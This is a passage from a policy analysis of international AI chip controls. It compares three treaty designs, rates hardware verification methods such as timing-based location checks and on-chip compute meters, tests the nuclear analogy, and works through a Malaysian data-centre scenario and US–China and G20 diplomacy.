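Under the proposed controls, governments would agree on production quotas for advanced chips and license their manufacturers to fill them, much as OPEC members coordinate oil output. Regulators would also track lithography machines, design software, photoresists and packaging equipment, and limit how many chips each buyer could purchase. Cloud companies would verify the identity and purpose of large customers. Eventually, the chips would count their calculations and stop at a set limit.

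Inspectors would compare factory records with shipments. A member could demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, as states can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A manufacturer that exceeded its quota could face fines or lose its licence and its supply of equipment. Joining would bring few direct benefits beyond protection from dangerous AI, although poorer countries might receive help with inspections.

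The proposal is vague about who would run the regime. It suggests a council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations. China belongs only to the United Nations, and Taiwan belongs to none of them. The proposal's examples of governments that would set quotas are the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. China would be unlikely to accept a production limit set by those governments.

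*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a narrower goal that China might share. Governments would track chips to keep them from terrorist groups and small pariah states. The great powers would keep their own AI programmes and threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking dominance. Joint monitoring of smuggling to terrorists is easier to imagine than a shared production quota, but it would not resolve the dispute over chip exports to China.

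| Task | Suppliers' club | Secure Chips Agreement | Pause Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled items | Common list | AI chips and the most advanced equipment | Chips, equipment, materials and large training runs |
| Permitted recipients | Each government decides, unless members respect refusals | States that the agency finds compliant | Approved buyers, up to a limit |
| Information and enforcement | Advance notice, shared licence data | Registry, audits, agency monitoring | Registry, factory inspections, checks on cloud customers |
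| Costs | Equal rules, no fund | Suppliers keep compliant customers | Possible subsidies for producing less |
| Disputes | Consultation | The agency reassesses compliance | A council sets rules, national regulators apply them |

All three proposals are weak on how to share costs. Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest to addressing this when they cite the American farm law of 1933, which paid farmers to grow less. Paying TSMC to make fewer AI chips would be far more expensive, and they do not say which governments would pay.

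### What hardware checks can verify

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. The ratings are based on published research, so secret work by governments or chipmakers may be further along. The table shows what an inspector could learn from some of the mechanisms.

| Question | Method | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a large data centre here? | Power records, heat images | Available, but cannot identify AI work |
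| Is this rented cluster training a model? | Software that recognises patterns of chip and network activity | Available if the cloud company cooperates |
| Who owns this chip? | Registry of unique identifiers | Near term |
| Where is this chip? | Timed signals | Near term |
| How many calculations has it done? | Tamper-resistant meter on the chip | Needs research |
| Did the developer train this model as declared? | Saved stages of training that an inspector can replay | Needs research |
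| Have several governments approved this training run? | Shared cryptographic keys | Speculative |

Location checks work by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

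If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. Belfield puts the delay from diversion to China at a few microseconds, but light covers only about a kilometre in that time. The real delay is thousands of times longer, which makes the location check easier.

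The taxonomy cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could hold the key. But a smuggler can leave a chip disconnected, and the inspector then learns only that it did not respond. The check also cannot identify the user, so a chip in Johor gives the same response whether its customer is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

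Software that recognises AI training has reached 95% accuracy in tests with ten kinds of model. Nobody has tested it systematically against customers who try to disguise their work. A developer can also split a training run between cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting threshold, in which case no single company sees the whole run.

The H100 also counts its own calculations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's built-in software. A meter that a hostile government could not easily alter would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Work begun in 2026 would therefore produce a usable system between about 2031 and 2034. The taxonomy estimates that chip production could become too dispersed for governments to impose such a meter by about 2032, or by 2036 if production spreads more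 slowly.

The taxonomy concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. That is true of a treaty like the Pause Button, which limits the compute used in each training run. A treaty that limited only how many chips each country owned could rely on inspections, which are possible now, and a registry, which is nearly ready. It would reveal less, but governments could start it years earlier.

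### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium. Both require expensive facilities, large amounts of power and a scarce input that only a few suppliers control.

Chips lose their value much faster than uranium does. This makes a ban effective, because a country that cannot buy new chips soon falls behind. But its old chips still work, and better algorithms let them do more. At the low end of the estimates that Barnett collected, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 of the same chips in two years. A ban can therefore keep a country from catching up with the leaders, but the country could still reach today's capabilities before long.

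Companies also sell millions of AI chips a year, and a chip gives off no radiation for a border detector to find. On the other hand, a few missing chips matter far less than a little missing uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, whereas training a leading model takes thousands of chips. An auditor can therefore rely on samples. Suppose a data centre has secretly sold 1,000 of its 10,000 registered chips, and an auditor asks to see 50 at random. The chance of finding at least one missing is:

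1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

If only 100 chips are missing, the chance of detection falls to about 39%, and the auditor would have to check about 300 chips to raise it to 95%. The method fails if the operator can forge identifiers or borrow chips from elsewhere, so the registry has to be in place before audits begin.

The biggest difference between AI chips and uranium centrifuges is that chips can be used remotely. A government that controls a centrifuge also controls what it produces, but a chip can pass every inspection while a customer abroad trains a model on it and downloads the result. A treaty modelled on the NPT would therefore need rules for cloud customers as well as for chips.

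The nuclear agencies' record is also more mixed than some proposals suggest. Al Ramiah and colleagues credit the IAEA with uncovering Iran's secret nuclear facilities, but Wasil and colleagues report that an exiled opposition group exposed the programme in 2002, and IAEA inspections followed. An AI agency would also depend partly on intelligence services and defectors.

### Ten thousand chips for a Malaysian data centre

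Suppose a Malaysian-owned company wants to buy 10,000 Nvidia H100s and rent 4,000 of them to a Chinese internet company. This situation is realistic. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the firm Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba. *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (Fortune, 2025) says that Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models there.

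The seller already needs an American licence, both because the chips are going to Malaysia and because the 4,000 rented chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 63 million, more than five times the remote access threshold.

A company must show a re-export licence from the country of origin to get a Malaysian export permit. The permit system does not explicitly cover chips already installed in Malaysian data centres, according to w.media's *Malaysia’s chip restrictions still stay despite lifting of ban*. Malaysia notified the system to the WTO in July 2026, citing the security exception (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026).

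A suppliers' club would change little for the buyer. The exporter would apply to its own government, which would notify the other members before approving the sale. If one of them had already refused to supply this data centre, the others would know. To control the rental, they would have to write a condition about customers into the licence and check that the data centre complied with it. Malaysia would have no vote on any of these steps.

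Under the **Secure Chips Agreement**, the Malaysian government would first have to pass the required laws and satisfy the agency. The data centre would then register its 10,000 chips, report large rental jobs and admit auditors. The Chinese company would have to give notice of its largest training runs, like any other customer. But compliance is judged state by state, so the agreement would need a further rule for customers whose home country has not joined. China would have less reason to join if these customers could rent freely, but if they could not, Malaysia would lose an important customer despite having complied.

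**The Pause Button** would require the chips to fit within the world production quota and the data centre's own purchase limit. If China belonged to the regime, the Chinese company would face the same identity checks and training limit as a Malaysian one. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ calculations as a possible initial ceiling. If training achieves perhaps 40% of an H100's rated speed, the 4,000 chips would reach the ceiling in:

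10²⁵ ÷ (4,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days

The company could then keep running the finished model but not train it further. Until chips could meter their own use, the company could easily exceed the ceiling in secret by dividing the training among several data centres.

### Objections and replies

Countries without a chip industry object that all three designs let a few suppliers decide who may develop AI. The NPT has drawn similar complaints because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. Belfield expects large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent limits on their access. Malaysia also has a lot to lose, having attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). *Malaysian Data Center Stocks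 Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that shares in one Malaysian company in the sector fell by as much as 19% in a day after the American rule appeared.

A regime could answer part of this objection by giving importers votes. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA's board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology and elects the other 22. A chip agency could divide its seats between suppliers and importers in a similar way. Governments would be less likely to accept remote off-switches, since few want a foreign power to be able to disable their data centres. Some engineers propose that a shutdown require approval from a majority of a defined set of governments. This would make abuse by one country less likely but would not protect a country that most of the others distrusted.

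All three designs also face the objection that withholding chips pushes China to make its own. The taxonomy cites a game-theoretic model that partly supports this objection, in which very strict controls speed up a rival's innovation and very lax ones let smuggling continue. Supporters of conditional access can reply that offering chips gives the rival less reason to replace them, but China has limited imports of the H200s it was allowed to buy, so it probably wants independence even when chips are available. Controls on chipmaking machines are a better answer, because they directly slow China's efforts to build factories and a suppliers' club could adopt them without China's consent.

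Others object that no agreement with China could be verified. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and secretly went on making biological weapons. Russia stopped inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in 2022. These are good reasons not to rely on promises, but they do not rule out every agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in the 1970s and used satellites to check, because neither would accept foreign inspectors. They could count large missile silos from space, and governments can look for large chip factories and data centres the same way. But governments cannot yet check the size of a training run that a hostile government wants to hide.

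American companies might also resist verification. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposal to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared exposing proprietary information. AI developers guard their methods at least as closely as drug companies do. China would be unlikely to admit inspectors if the United States refused them.

### The US–China dialogue and the 2027 G20

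The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

The dialogue between the United States and China brings together the two governments whose consent a worldwide limit on compute would need most. It could begin with modest steps, such as warning each other about chips that reach terrorist groups or exchanging lists of their largest data centres, which each side could check against its own satellite images. It is a poor place to negotiate export controls because Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are absent, and Washington could trade away restrictions for which their companies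 had already given up sales.

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to agree on a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and the EU, as well as Indonesia and Brazil, which are subject to the November rule. Taiwan and Malaysia are not members. G20 declarations are not binding, and because the group works by consensus, Russia could block a common control list, as it can in Wassenaar.

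Britain could more realistically seek a common way to measure compute and report large data centres. The compact's independent checks could also develop into the kind of safeguards the Secure Chips Agreement depends on. Belfield expected the AI agency to begin among American allies, without China. If China helped write the standards at the G20, it would have less reason to dismiss them as American rules, even if it refused to let foreign inspectors apply them.
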